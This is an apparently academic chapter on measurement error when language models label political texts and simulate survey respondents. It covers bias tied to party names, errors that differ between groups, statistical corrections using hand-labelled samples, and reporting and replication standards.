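Differential error requires some connection between the group and the model's mistakes, and the simplest is the group's name in the text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested this connection by repeating an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run with ten human coders. The coders judged whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were positive, negative or neutral about immigration. Each statement named one of four parties as its source or named none, with otherwise identical wording. Two ChatGPT models and two Llama models labelled every statement in all five versions.

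| Party named | Change in the models' positive labels | Change in their negative labels | Effect on human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 points | −10.9 points | More positive |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points | None found |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points | More negative |

The name of the centre-right People's Party also made the models' labels somewhat more negative but had no clear effect on the human coders. Adding the Social Democrats' name to unattributed statements that GPT-4o had labelled neutral changed 18% of the labels to positive and none to negative. The human coders changed their labels about equally often in both directions, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a response to the party.

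Telling the models to ignore the party did not stop its name from influencing the labels, and the instruction made labels for the Greens and Social Democrats even more positive. Researchers who want to prevent this influence should therefore delete the name from the text. Deletion does not fully protect against it, because a model may still recognise a party from its slogans.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers note that a party's name can also be legitimate evidence of what a statement means. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be a promise of help or a threat, depending on who says it. This justifies giving the model the party's name when the aim is to classify individual statements correctly, but not when the aim is to find out whether the parties differ, because the model would then be using an assumption about the answer to produce the data.

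The effect also depends on the subject. In a second test, with 200 statements on mostly less divisive topics, the models showed no systematic differences between parties. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results cover only German-language texts about Austrian politics.

A model can make more errors on one group's texts because of the topics that group writes about, even when no name is given. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), newer models labeled about 26,000 comments from the TikTok accounts of German parties as anti-immigrant or not. Three of the four combinations of model and prompt too often flagged comments about border control and economic competition as anti-immigrant. If one party's commenters write about borders more than another's, these labels would make that party's commenters look more hostile to immigrants than they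 are.

### Softened, exaggerated and cancelled errors

Other errors follow from a label's meaning. In surveys, people tend to give answers that others will approve of, which researchers call social-desirability bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* looks for a similar bias in annotation, using six tasks on tweets. For example, under the plain prompt, the three models labelled between 27.9% and 43.9% of the abortion tweets as "opposed", while people labelled 67.5% that way.

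This kind of error makes groups look more alike. Suppose Zephyr, the model with the lowest figure, found 41% of the opposed tweets in every group and labelled no other tweets as opposed. This would produce its overall result. If 80% of one group's tweets and 20% of another's were opposed, the reported shares would be 33% and 8%. A researcher studying polarisation would then measure a gap of 25 points instead of 60.

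Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets as hate speech and put the overall share of hate speech at 75.2%, compared with 43.0% in the human labels. Zephyr's estimate was also 43.0%, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. These two errors cancelled out only because the true share happened to be 43%. With the same error rates, Zephyr's estimate would be 33% for a group whose true share was 20%, and 51% for one whose true share was 60%.

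The audit does not establish that tuning caused these errors, because the three models also differ in their pretraining. Each has only about 7 billion parameters, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current leading models. But matching a known total is weak evidence that labels are good, whatever the model's size.

Model labels can also exaggerate a relationship. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared expert and model labels of left, centre or right for 9,830 news articles. It estimated how much an article's tone towards a topic affected its label. For example, a warmer tone towards Donald Trump made a "right" label more likely. For six strongly partisan topics, including healthcare and the Democratic Party, tone affected expert and model labels in the same direction. But when models had no extra training on expert labels, the effect on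 their labels was about two to three times as large as the effect on expert labels.

Purely random errors would normally weaken such a relationship, so the larger effects suggest that the models relied more on tone than the experts did. Part of the result for Llama may have another cause, because the same model measured the tone of the articles for the whole study. If it misread an article, the error could affect both the article's tone score and its ideology label. GPT-4o-mini's effects were also inflated, although it did not measure tone. After it was trained on expert labels, its effects moved closer to the human ones. Without this training, a researcher could have trusted the models for the direction of the main partisan effects, but not for their size.

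### Where models match human coders

Newer models do much better on a different test. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 models and three doctoral students independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. The tasks included finding negative campaigning, moral language and references to taxes. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

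On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61. All the models except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had alphas between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' average alpha fell to 0.28, and these models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The models disagreed with the students mostly on texts the students disagreed on. Crowd workers, whom social scientists have often hired for such tasks, agreed with the students less than the models did.

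Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's label may differ from a human's because the text or the instructions are ambiguous, rather than because the model made a mistake. For one task they wrote clearer rules, and agreement among the students labeling the texts rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models improved too.

The comparison sets a fairly low human standard because the students, unlike a professional coding team, had no training on the tasks and could not discuss difficult cases. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow, although the main findings held in three studies with original codebooks.

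Even when overall agreement is equal, error rates may differ between parties. If one party's speeches are full of irony, both people and models may label them less accurately, and those errors could create a false gap between the parties. But error rates need not differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compares model labels with those of people from different demographic groups on three datasets. The largest gap was in ethnicity, with an error rate of 38% for Black evaluators and 23% to 30% for other ethnic groups, but none of the 21 differences tested was significant after correction for multiple tests.

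### How often the conclusion changes

Another way to judge a model's labels is to substitute them for the human labels in a finished study and check whether the result holds. Yang and Wang did this with two published studies and eight models. The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. Human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. The scores from all eight models also gave a positive effect, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

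The second study was about Russian state television. According to the original labels, it mentioned Russian officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The original labels came from crowd workers, and it is difficult to decide whether a report credits or blames an official, so the original finding could also be wrong. Even so, a researcher who used only one model could have published either conclusion without seeing any sign of a problem.

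Baumann and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They had 18 models label the texts for 37 tasks, using several prompts for each, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each by comparing two groups of texts, first with human labels and then with model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels changed whether the difference was significant or reversed its direction.

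| Labels from | False difference found | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

For the best models, the combined risk was about 31%. This figure averages the error rate for hypotheses with no real difference and the error rate for hypotheses with a real difference, weighting them equally, so it does not mean that 31% of published findings are wrong. In a field where most tested differences are real, the rate of missed and reversed differences would matter more.

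The first column is the most relevant to differential error. Random labels rarely produced a false difference, because their mistakes affected both groups alike. GPT-4o produced false differences about three times as often, which suggests that its mistakes were often related to the groups. The larger Llama model missed far fewer real differences than the smaller one but found just as many false ones.

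The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology tasks. High accuracy did not guarantee a low risk. On one task, some labels reached an F1 score of 0.93, yet half the conclusions were wrong.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and model labels give 0.051, the conclusion from the model labels counts as wrong even though the two estimates may be almost the same. The error rate approached 70% when the p-value from human labels was close to 0.05, but errors were still common when it was far from 0.05.

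Ambiguous texts are not the whole explanation either. When several people had labelled the same text, Baumann and colleagues kept it only if the labels agreed. They found no relationship between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Good agreement among coders therefore does not show that a model's labels are safe to use in a regression, though a clear codebook is still worth having for other reasons.

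### The developer's part and the researcher's part

If the labels change when the researcher switches models but keeps the same prompt, the cause is something the developers did differently, whereas a change that appears when only the prompt varies comes from the researcher's choice. Wang and Song (2026) show both effects in *When the Text Is Silent*, using three commercial models. They wrote short texts about people with the names of 995 public figures. The models had to label each person's occupation, age and country from the text alone, and answer "cannot determine" if the text did not contain the information.

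When the text contradicted what the models had learned in training about the famous person, all three answered from the text. When the text left the information out, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine", while GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time. It never did this for invented names. All three models received the same prompt, so this difference comes from the developers.

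The researcher can make the problem worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 17.0% to 29.3% with an added sentence promising a bonus for specific answers, and to 25.7% with a warning that the project would remove inaccurate annotators. Replacing the names with a placeholder reduced the rate to zero.

Checking these labels against an encyclopedia would not have revealed the problem, because 98.6% of the unsupported labels were true of the famous person. They would still distort a comparison between well-known politicians and obscure ones. For example, if researchers measure how often speeches mention the speaker's profession, the model would add mentions only for the speakers it recognises.

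A better prompt can correct only some of what a model has learned. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, tested nine models on five datasets with different definitions of toxic, hateful or offensive language. Models did better when their own explanation of the concept was close to the dataset's definition. Improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial mistakes, and rarely those made with high confidence. The models were about as confident with the wrong definition in the prompt as with the right one, so a high confidence score does not show that a label follows the researcher's definition.

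Some changes to the question make a large difference. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 in a single question whether each TikTok comment was anti-immigrant, it flagged 30.2% of the comments. They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. With this version, GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8%, and its balance of false alarms and misses was similar to that of human labels. An open-weight Qwen model flagged 30.6% with the same two questions, so the wording did not work as well for another developer's model.

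Prompt wording may affect a study's conclusions more than Baumann and colleagues' figures suggest. In their analysis of what predicts a wrong conclusion, the task accounts for 21% of the explained variation, the accuracy of the labels for 8%, and the type and detail of the prompt for about 0.1%. But all the predictors together explain only 15% of the variation. Accuracy is also a separate predictor, so the 0.1% leaves out any effect a prompt has by making the labels more accurate.

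Researchers also choose which result to report. For 69.7% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, Baumann and colleagues could find at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a false significant difference, using only the seven best models and the available prompts. A researcher who tries several combinations and stops at the first interesting result could report such a difference without intending to mislead anyone.

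The models tested were GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, all from 2024 or 2025. Models of late 2026 follow instructions better and probably make fewer mistakes, so the 31% is not an estimate for them. The results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna show that newer models can still make systematic errors, but not how often these errors would change a study's conclusion.

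### Checking the errors group by group

A reviewer should look for two error rates in each group of texts: the share of real cases the model missed and the share of other texts it wrongly flagged. Neither overall accuracy nor a slant score can replace them.

Estimating these rates takes more hand-coded texts than most people would expect. In the hostile-speech example, a random check of 50 speeches per party would include about 35 non-hostile ones from each. The model would wrongly flag about two of party A's and five of party B's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researcher would need about 140 non-hostile speeches per party to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 5% and 15%, which means hand-coding about 200 speeches from each.

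Two tests that take less work than hand-coding can reveal a problem earlier. The researcher can swap or remove the party names in a few hundred texts and see whether the labels change. They can also repeat the main comparison with a model from another developer and with a reworded prompt, and report every result. If the difference changes sign, the conclusion is not ready for publication. Even if the conclusion holds, the models may share an error, so these tests do not replace the hand-coded texts.

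Small differences between groups are the hardest to defend. Suppose 30% of each party's speeches are hostile, and the model wrongly flags 5% of one party's non-hostile speeches and 8% of the other's. Those errors alone create a gap of about 2 points. Detecting that difference in error rates would take about 1,500 hand-coded speeches per party, more than the 1,000 each party gave. Researchers can also use human labels to correct the estimate itself, but Baumann and colleagues found that the corrections they tested reduced false findings while missing more real ones.

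## Correcting the results with human data

A hand-coded sample can show whether a model makes more mistakes on one party's speeches than on another's. If the researcher draws the sample at random, they can also use it to estimate the error in the reported percentages and subtract it.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

The model labels all the texts, and people label a small random sample of them. The researcher then compares the two sets of labels within the sample and uses the difference to correct the model's result for the other texts:

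corrected share = model's share in the other texts − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this method that also covers medians and regression coefficients. The paper notes that survey statisticians already knew the formula for a mean as the "difference estimator". *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) develops a closely related method for social science called design-based supervised learning.

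The correction works because the model's bias enters the formula twice, with opposite signs. Suppose the model overstates the share of hostile speeches by four percentage points. Because the sample is random, the model overstates the share there by four points on average too, and the two errors cancel. They cancel whether the bias comes from the training text, the tuning or a hidden system prompt, so the method also works for closed models. Egami and colleagues prove that the same holds for regression coefficients in large samples, however biased the model's labels are.

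Each text must have a known, nonzero probability of being selected for hand-labeling, but the probabilities can differ. For example, a researcher could hand-label a random half of the speeches that the model flagged and a random tenth of the rest, then weight each speech in the first group by two and each in the second by ten. If the researcher leaves out all short speeches, the sample contains no information about the model's errors on them. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that choosing the most recent, most ambiguous or easiest texts to hand-code also invalidates the correction.

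The method also treats the human labels as correct. The researcher should not use the same labels to improve the prompt, because the model would look more accurate on the sample than it is on other texts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) therefore advises keeping these labels strictly apart from prompt examples and training data.

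For a regression, design-based supervised learning gives every text a corrected label. A small statistical model, trained on other hand-labelled texts, first predicts the human label from the language model's label and other information. Texts that nobody read keep this prediction. For hand-labelled texts, the formula is:

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

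Suppose people read one speech in six and label one of them not hostile (0), although the model predicted 0.8. Its corrected label is 0.8 + 6 × (0 − 0.8) = −4.0. This value makes no sense for a single speech, but the speech also represents five that nobody read, and the errors average out over the whole collection. The researcher then uses the corrected labels as the outcome in the regression. Egami and colleagues' original method does not cover studies that use the labels as an explanatory variable.

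### Correcting the gap between two parties

In the earlier example, a model labelled 1,000 speeches from each of two parties. It labelled 27.5% of party A's speeches and 34.5% of party B's as hostile, but the true share was 30% in both. Now suppose that people and the model both label the same additional 200 speeches from each party.

On average, people would find 60 hostile speeches in each sample. The model would find 55 in party A's and 69 in party B's, so the corrections are +2.5 and −4.5 points.

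| | Party A | Party B | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's share | 27.5% | 34.5% | 7 points |
| Expected correction | +2.5 points | −4.5 points | −7 points |
| Corrected share | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Standard error, uncorrected | 1.4 points | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error, corrected | 2.6 points | 3.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Standard error, hand labels alone | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 4.6 points |

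The researcher has to calculate the correction separately for each party. A single correction for all 400 speeches would lower both shares by 1 point, to 26.5% and 33.5%, and leave the false gap unchanged.

The standard error of each corrected share has two parts:

standard error = √(variance of the model's errors / hand-labelled texts + variance of the model's labels / other texts)

The correction removes the false gap, but also most of the apparent precision. The uncorrected 95% interval for the gap runs from 3 to 11 points and excludes the true value. The corrected interval extends about 8 points on either side of its estimate, so a real gap of 7 points would reach significance only about four times in ten. The 1,000 machine labels per party add about as much precision as 45 extra hand labels.

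Labelling more speeches by machine would help only a little. It would shrink the second part of the formula, but the first part depends on the number of hand-labelled speeches. Even with unlimited machine labels, the standard error of the gap would still be about 3.6 points.

### When machine labels make the estimate less precise

For party B, the model mislabels 16.5% of speeches, and the corrected share is hardly more precise than the share from hand labels alone. With a slightly worse model, the corrected share would be the less precise of the two, because subtracting a noisy measure of the error would add more uncertainty than the extra speeches remove.

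*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying both of the model's shares by a weight calculated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 uses only the hand labels. In the speech example, the best weights would be about 0.66 for party A and 0.50 for party B, which would reduce the standard error of the gap from 4.1 to 3.5 points. In large samples, the weighted estimate should be at least as precise as one from the hand labels alone.

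In tests by Egami and colleagues, the gain over using hand labels alone depended on the model's accuracy. In one dataset, a model identified misinformation with 78% accuracy, but its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time. After correction with 100 hand labels, 96% of the intervals contained it, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for hand labels alone. For toxic language, the same model was only 57% accurate, and its estimate was off by 35 points. The correction removed this bias too, but the typical error was 4.9 points, almost the same as the 5.0 for hand labels alone.

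### Twenty-one remedies compared

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies on the labelling tasks described earlier. Some remedies chose texts for hand-labelling at random, while others chose texts on which the model had low confidence or was predicted to make mistakes. The remedies also differed in how they used the hand labels. Some discarded the model's labels altogether, some replaced them only where hand labels existed, and some applied a statistical correction.

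Replacing a few of the model's labels with hand labels hardly helped without a correction. The mixed labels still produced a false difference in 30% to 38% of cases where no real difference existed. Confidence-driven inference, one of the corrections, lowered this rate to about the intended 5% with only 100 hand labels. With 100 hand labels and no model, the rate was about 10%.

The corrections also missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mix did. Baumann and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable statistical trade-off rather than a fault in the methods. Their benchmark used all the human labels in each dataset, often thousands, and a result based on 100 labels will miss many of the differences that thousands can detect. A non-significant corrected result may therefore mean only that the researcher hand-labelled too few texts.

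Using 1,000 hand labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%. But the datasets contained at most about 10,000 texts, so the model had few unread texts to label. It could contribute more in a collection of a million. Baumann and colleagues also found that labels from strong models can reduce the overall risk when a researcher has very few hand labels.

They suggest using the uncorrected mix when missing a real effect would be worse than finding a false one, as in replications. This advice is risky for comparisons between groups, because a replication method that finds false differences a third of the time could confirm a false original result. Reporting the corrected estimate with its wide interval would show readers how uncertain the result is.

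### When every language model gets the sign wrong

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera applied design-based supervised learning to three published datasets. They ran the same regression with human labels and with labels from several language models.

The first dataset contains tweets by members of the US Congress, which people had labelled as civil or uncivil. According to the human labels, Republicans were slightly less uncivil than Democrats. All ten combinations of language model and prompt gave the opposite result, and eight of these results were statistically significant. The correction brought every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human-label estimate, even for a version of GPT-5.5-mini that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets.

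The other two datasets showed smaller problems. In one, which tracked how often newspaper articles conveyed a foreign threat, GPT-5.5 came close to the human result, Llama and Mistral overstated the trend, and GPT-5.5-mini understated it. In the third, on negative campaign advertising by incumbents and challengers, the best models matched the human result and others exaggerated the effect. The correction worked in both cases, but a researcher could not have known beforehand which model needed it least.

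The corrected results for the tweets were imprecise. With a tenth of the tweets hand-labelled, the average 95% intervals had these widths:

| Source of the estimate | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Worst language model, corrected | 0.46 |
| Best language model, corrected | 0.30 |
| Hand labels alone | 0.25 |
| Human labels for every tweet | 0.08 |

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera narrowed the interval by combining three open-weight models, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the three models' labels, then used its predicted probability in the correction. This avoids guessing which model is best, and the interval was 23% narrower than with the best single model. It was still about as wide as the interval from hand labels alone, so the language models added essentially no precision in this study.

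The models also shared many of their mistakes. The five best combinations of model and prompt all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, a tenth of the total. When at least one combination in a pair mislabelled a tweet, both did so 52% of the time on average. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%.

RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model that researchers train on labelled examples, correctly labelled 182 of those 298 tweets. Its labels gave a result close to the human one without any correction. But in each round of the test, it was trained on nine-tenths of the human labels, far more than a researcher with a small sample would have. Training such a model is a good option for a team that can label thousands of texts by hand and can still use those labels to correct its results.

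### Adding simulated respondents to real ones

The same method works for surveys. The researcher asks a random sample of people a question, then simulates answers for those people and for a much larger group for whom only characteristics such as age and education are known. The researcher then uses the difference between the real and simulated answers in the sample to correct the average for the larger group. *Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper on using these models in economics, concludes that simulated people can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it. Combining survey samples with statistical predictions is an older practice, which *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces back to at least 1982.

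Some researchers skip the correction if a simulation has matched earlier human results. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier matches cannot rule out bias in a new study, because even small errors can distort a result if they are related to the variables being compared. They cite Cui and colleagues, who found that models gave significant results for up to 83% of effects that had not been significant in people.

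*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections using 100 human answers to each of three US survey questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Before correction, four ways of simulating people gave estimates that were off by 35% to 86% on average. The paper's summary gives a range of 24% to 86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model. After correction with a tuned weight, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%.

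Most of this improvement came from the 100 people's answers. The average weight on the simulated answers was 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates depended little on the model. Adding the simulated answers improved precision by no more than 14 extra respondents would have. With the weight fixed at 1, the estimates were on average less precise than those from the 100 people alone.

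A short formula explains why the gains are small. With the best weight and a very large number of simulated people, n real respondents are worth:

n / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the simulated and real answers of the same individuals. The highest correlation that Choi and colleagues found in their Korean survey was 0.37, which would make a sample of 100 people about as precise as one of 116. Doubling the effective sample size would require a correlation of about 0.71. If a model gives every simulated person the same answer, as often happens, the simulated averages cancel and only the human average remains.

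Larger studies show similar gains. Hullman and colleagues report an experiment by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Better models could raise this figure, but people's answers change from one occasion to the next, which limits how well any model can predict them. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has enough human answers to measure the bias reliably still needs the simulated ones. The extra work makes most sense when a study is so expensive that a 10% gain would save a lot of money.

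Correcting with a small sample can also make a good estimate worse. Choi and colleagues corrected several simulations with answers from 74 people. The true average rating of false COVID-19 claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. The correction moved one simulation's estimate closer to the truth, from 1.77 to 2.12, but moved another's further from it, from 2.02 to 2.11. The four simulations not trained on these 74 people all had corrected estimates of 2.11 or 2.12, presumably because the estimates followed the sample's average.

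The correction hardly changed the estimates from models that Choi and colleagues had trained on those same 74 people. A model that has memorised people's answers makes no errors on them, so the correction has no error to subtract. Researchers who want to both train a model and correct its results therefore have to divide their human data. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers this way, the error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction.

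A corrected total can also hide errors in subgroups. In the diet survey, one correction for the whole population reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. To compare men and women, the researcher would need a large enough human sample of each to correct their results separately. The correction also doesn't change the individual simulated answers, so researchers can't use them as unbiased data for a different question.

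GESIS, a German social science institute, plans to build such corrections into a multi-year survey. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer et al., 2026) describes a design in which each person answers only some of the questions and a model fills in the rest. Different people get different questions in each round, so respondents may eventually answer questions the model once answered for them. The team would then check the model's predictions against survey results not yet published. So far, the team has tested only recruitment. Of 1,201 people surveyed in June 2026, 69% said they would probably join such a panel, compared with 83% for an ordinary one.

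### Errors that remain after the correction

Errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected result. If coders overstate the hostility in party B's speeches by 7 points, the corrected gap will also be about 7 points too large, and more hand-labelling will make the estimate more precise without removing the error. Hiding party names from the coders reduces this risk, as does choosing coders from both sides and comparing their labels for each party. Survey corrections rely on what people are willing to tell an interviewer, which may differ from what they think.

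Fang and colleagues mention that coders can save time by having a strong language model draft the labels and then verifying them. But if the coders accept too many drafts, the model's errors become part of the human standard and the correction can't remove them.

Without human answers, researchers cannot measure the model's error. Hullman and colleagues mention proposals to simulate people from the past, whose answers often cannot be collected. A researcher could borrow a correction from another country or decade, but would have to assume that the model makes the same errors in both settings. Weighting the human sample by age or education helps only if those characteristics account for the differences between the two populations. If the texts cover several periods, Fang and colleagues recommend including texts from each period in the hand-labelled sample.

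Relying on volunteers can cause a similar problem. In the GESIS test, people willing to join the mixed panel had a more positive attitude to AI than those who were not, with average scores of 3.63 and 3.13. If only willing people take part, the correction will move the simulated answers towards the views of people who are more positive about AI.

If the model changes after the sample is labelled, the correction can itself introduce bias. Suppose an update reduces the share of party B's non-hostile speeches that the model wrongly flags from 15% to 5%. The model would then label 27.5% of party B's speeches as hostile. Subtracting the old correction of 4.5 points would give 23%, while party A's figure would still be 30%. The researcher would find a false gap of 7 points in the opposite direction.

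To prevent this, the researcher can shuffle the hand-labelled texts in with the others, run them all through the model as one batch and save the output. Later updates to the model then don't affect the result. If the researcher switches to a new model, it has to label the hand-labelled sample again along with the other texts, but the human labels remain valid.

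## Reporting the study and limiting its claims

Readers can judge a corrected estimate only if they know which model produced the labels and how the researcher checked them. Two recent guides set out what to report. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, present GUIDE-LLM, a list of 14 core items. For this list, 68 researchers rated 29 candidate items, and 80 researchers then voted on a revised set of 22. An item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose disclosure standards for political and social science that go further on prompts and labelled data.

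| Information | GUIDE-LLM | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version, date, access route | Core item | Included |
| Final prompt, system prompt, settings, number of runs | Core items | Included |
| Memory across sessions | Core item | No separate item |
| Prompts tried along the way | Optional item on the reasons for the design | Summary of what changed and how it affected the output |
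| Human validation | Core item, with no set method | Release of the codebook and labelled texts |
| Raw outputs | Optional | Statement of whether they are available |
| Results from other models | Optional | Recommended |
| Possible bias affecting the conclusions | Optional | No separate item, but correction with human labels recommended |
| Funding and ties to AI companies | Core item | No separate item |

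All 80 voters wanted the core list to include the exact model and version. Conversation transcripts received 53 votes, one too few for inclusion. The item on possible bias received 48, and comparison with other models or methods received 39. Several voters said informally that they had favoured items that apply to almost every study. That is reasonable for a minimum list, but it means a researcher can complete all 14 items without revealing whether the model makes more mistakes on one party's texts. For example, a researcher could satisfy the validation item by reporting "87% agreement with human coders", but the model that found a false gap between two parties in the hostile-speech example was also 87% accurate.

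Anyone comparing groups should therefore complete the optional items on bias and other models. Neither guide has a separate item for refusals or error rates by group, so the researcher has to add both. The paper should also give the language of the texts and prompts, and mention any translation.

*How to use GUIDE-LLM* recommends completing the checklist during the research, when details such as the model version are still easy to find, and filling in the relevant parts separately for each model. If one model writes answers and another judges them, readers need the details of both.

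Timoneda and Vallejo Vera think it is unrealistic to ask researchers to report every prompt they tried, and they accept that a summary will not stop anyone from choosing the prompt with the most attractive result. But a script can save each prompt and its output automatically. The researcher can then publish the file and show the main estimate under every prompt used to label the full set of texts. Readers would see if, for example, only one prompt in twelve produced the reported difference.

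### Replication without identical output

Even with all this information, another researcher may get different labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible results. The original researcher repeats the run and reports the average and spread of the accuracy scores, the share of texts whose label changes, and the spread of the regression estimates. A replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average.

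Suppose 20 runs on the hostile speeches give an average gap of 7.0 percentage points between the parties, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The margin runs from 5.8 to 8.2. A second team that finds a gap of 6.5 points has replicated the result, even if dozens of speeches received different labels.

The two-standard-deviation rule is stricter for consistent models than for erratic ones, which get a wide margin and pass easily. The three F1 scores reported for Gemma 4 on political advertisements would give a margin of 0.511 to 0.515, so a rerun scoring 0.510 would fail over a difference that hardly matters. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, a margin based on three runs would exclude about 22% of new runs of the same model, compared with about 7% for a margin based on 20. A margin stated in units that matter to the study, such as one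 percentage point in the gap between parties, would not be wider for an erratic model.

### Why a stable result can still be wrong

The true gap in the hostile-speech example is zero, but the model wrongly flags more of party B's speeches in every run. Each result is the sum of three parts:

result of one run = true gap + the model's bias + random variation between runs

Averaging 20 runs reduces the typical random variation from 0.6 points to about 0.13 but leaves the bias at 7 points. Because the bias remains, the second team would replicate the first team's incorrect result.

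The spread between runs also leaves out the uncertainty from having only 1,000 speeches per party, which gives the uncorrected gap a standard error of 2.1 points. A paper that reports the spread of 0.6 as its whole margin of error makes the result look far more certain than it is. Papers should report the two figures separately, next to the estimate corrected with human labels.

### Deciding what the result is about

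Argyle and colleagues want researchers to name the target of inference before they start. The target is what the result is supposed to teach readers about, which could be a model, a collection of texts or a population. They also want researchers to validate the model in every study, because good performance on one task does not carry over to another task or a newer model. An earlier paper showing that GPT-4o labels tweets well is therefore not enough to justify using GPT-5.5 on speeches. Using only old, saved models would avoid some model changes, but researchers would miss newer models that may do the task better.

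One way to register a study in advance is to finish the validation first and then register the exact model, settings and prompt. Another is to register the standard a model must meet and choose the model later, which suits long projects because a company may replace the model partway through.

The second route depends on choosing the right standard. The model that produced the false gap would have met a requirement of 85% accuracy. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to set the target according to how they will use the labels. A researcher comparing parties, for example, could set a maximum difference in labeling error rates between them.

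| Evidence | Claim it supports | What a wider claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt, saved answers | What this version answered on that date | Repeated runs, reworded prompts, answer options in different orders |
| One model, repeated runs, several prompts | How this version tended to answer at that time | The same test on other developers' models and on later versions |
| Several models, tested again later | A tendency that these models share | For a claim about texts: human labels for a random sample of them |
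| Model labels, corrected with a random hand-labelled sample from each group | How the groups' texts differ in this collection | For other texts: a hand-labelled sample of those texts. For a claim about people: separate evidence of what they think |
| Simulated answers, corrected with answers from a random sample of people | How that population answers these questions at that time | New human answers for another country, year or question |

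Testing more models does not replace human labels, because the models may all make the same error. One model with a good hand-labelled sample can support a claim about the texts. Argyle and colleagues see no need for every paper to compare all models and prompts.

Negative results need the same care. One success shows that a model can do a task, but Argyle and colleagues warn that one failure does not show that language models in general cannot do it.

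### Does a finding outlast its models?

Waight and colleagues submitted their study of state media and language models to *Nature* in October 2024, and the journal accepted it in April 2026. By the time it was published, the companies had essentially retired the models it tested, as the team explains in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The team therefore reran analyses on newer models and published the results alongside the paper. According to the article, they reran all the analyses, but the *Nature* paper lists three of the six studies: the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English answers, and the comparison across countries.

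The cross-country test used nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because the models changed, this is a test of robustness rather than replication in Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's terms. The main pattern held. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's own language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English.

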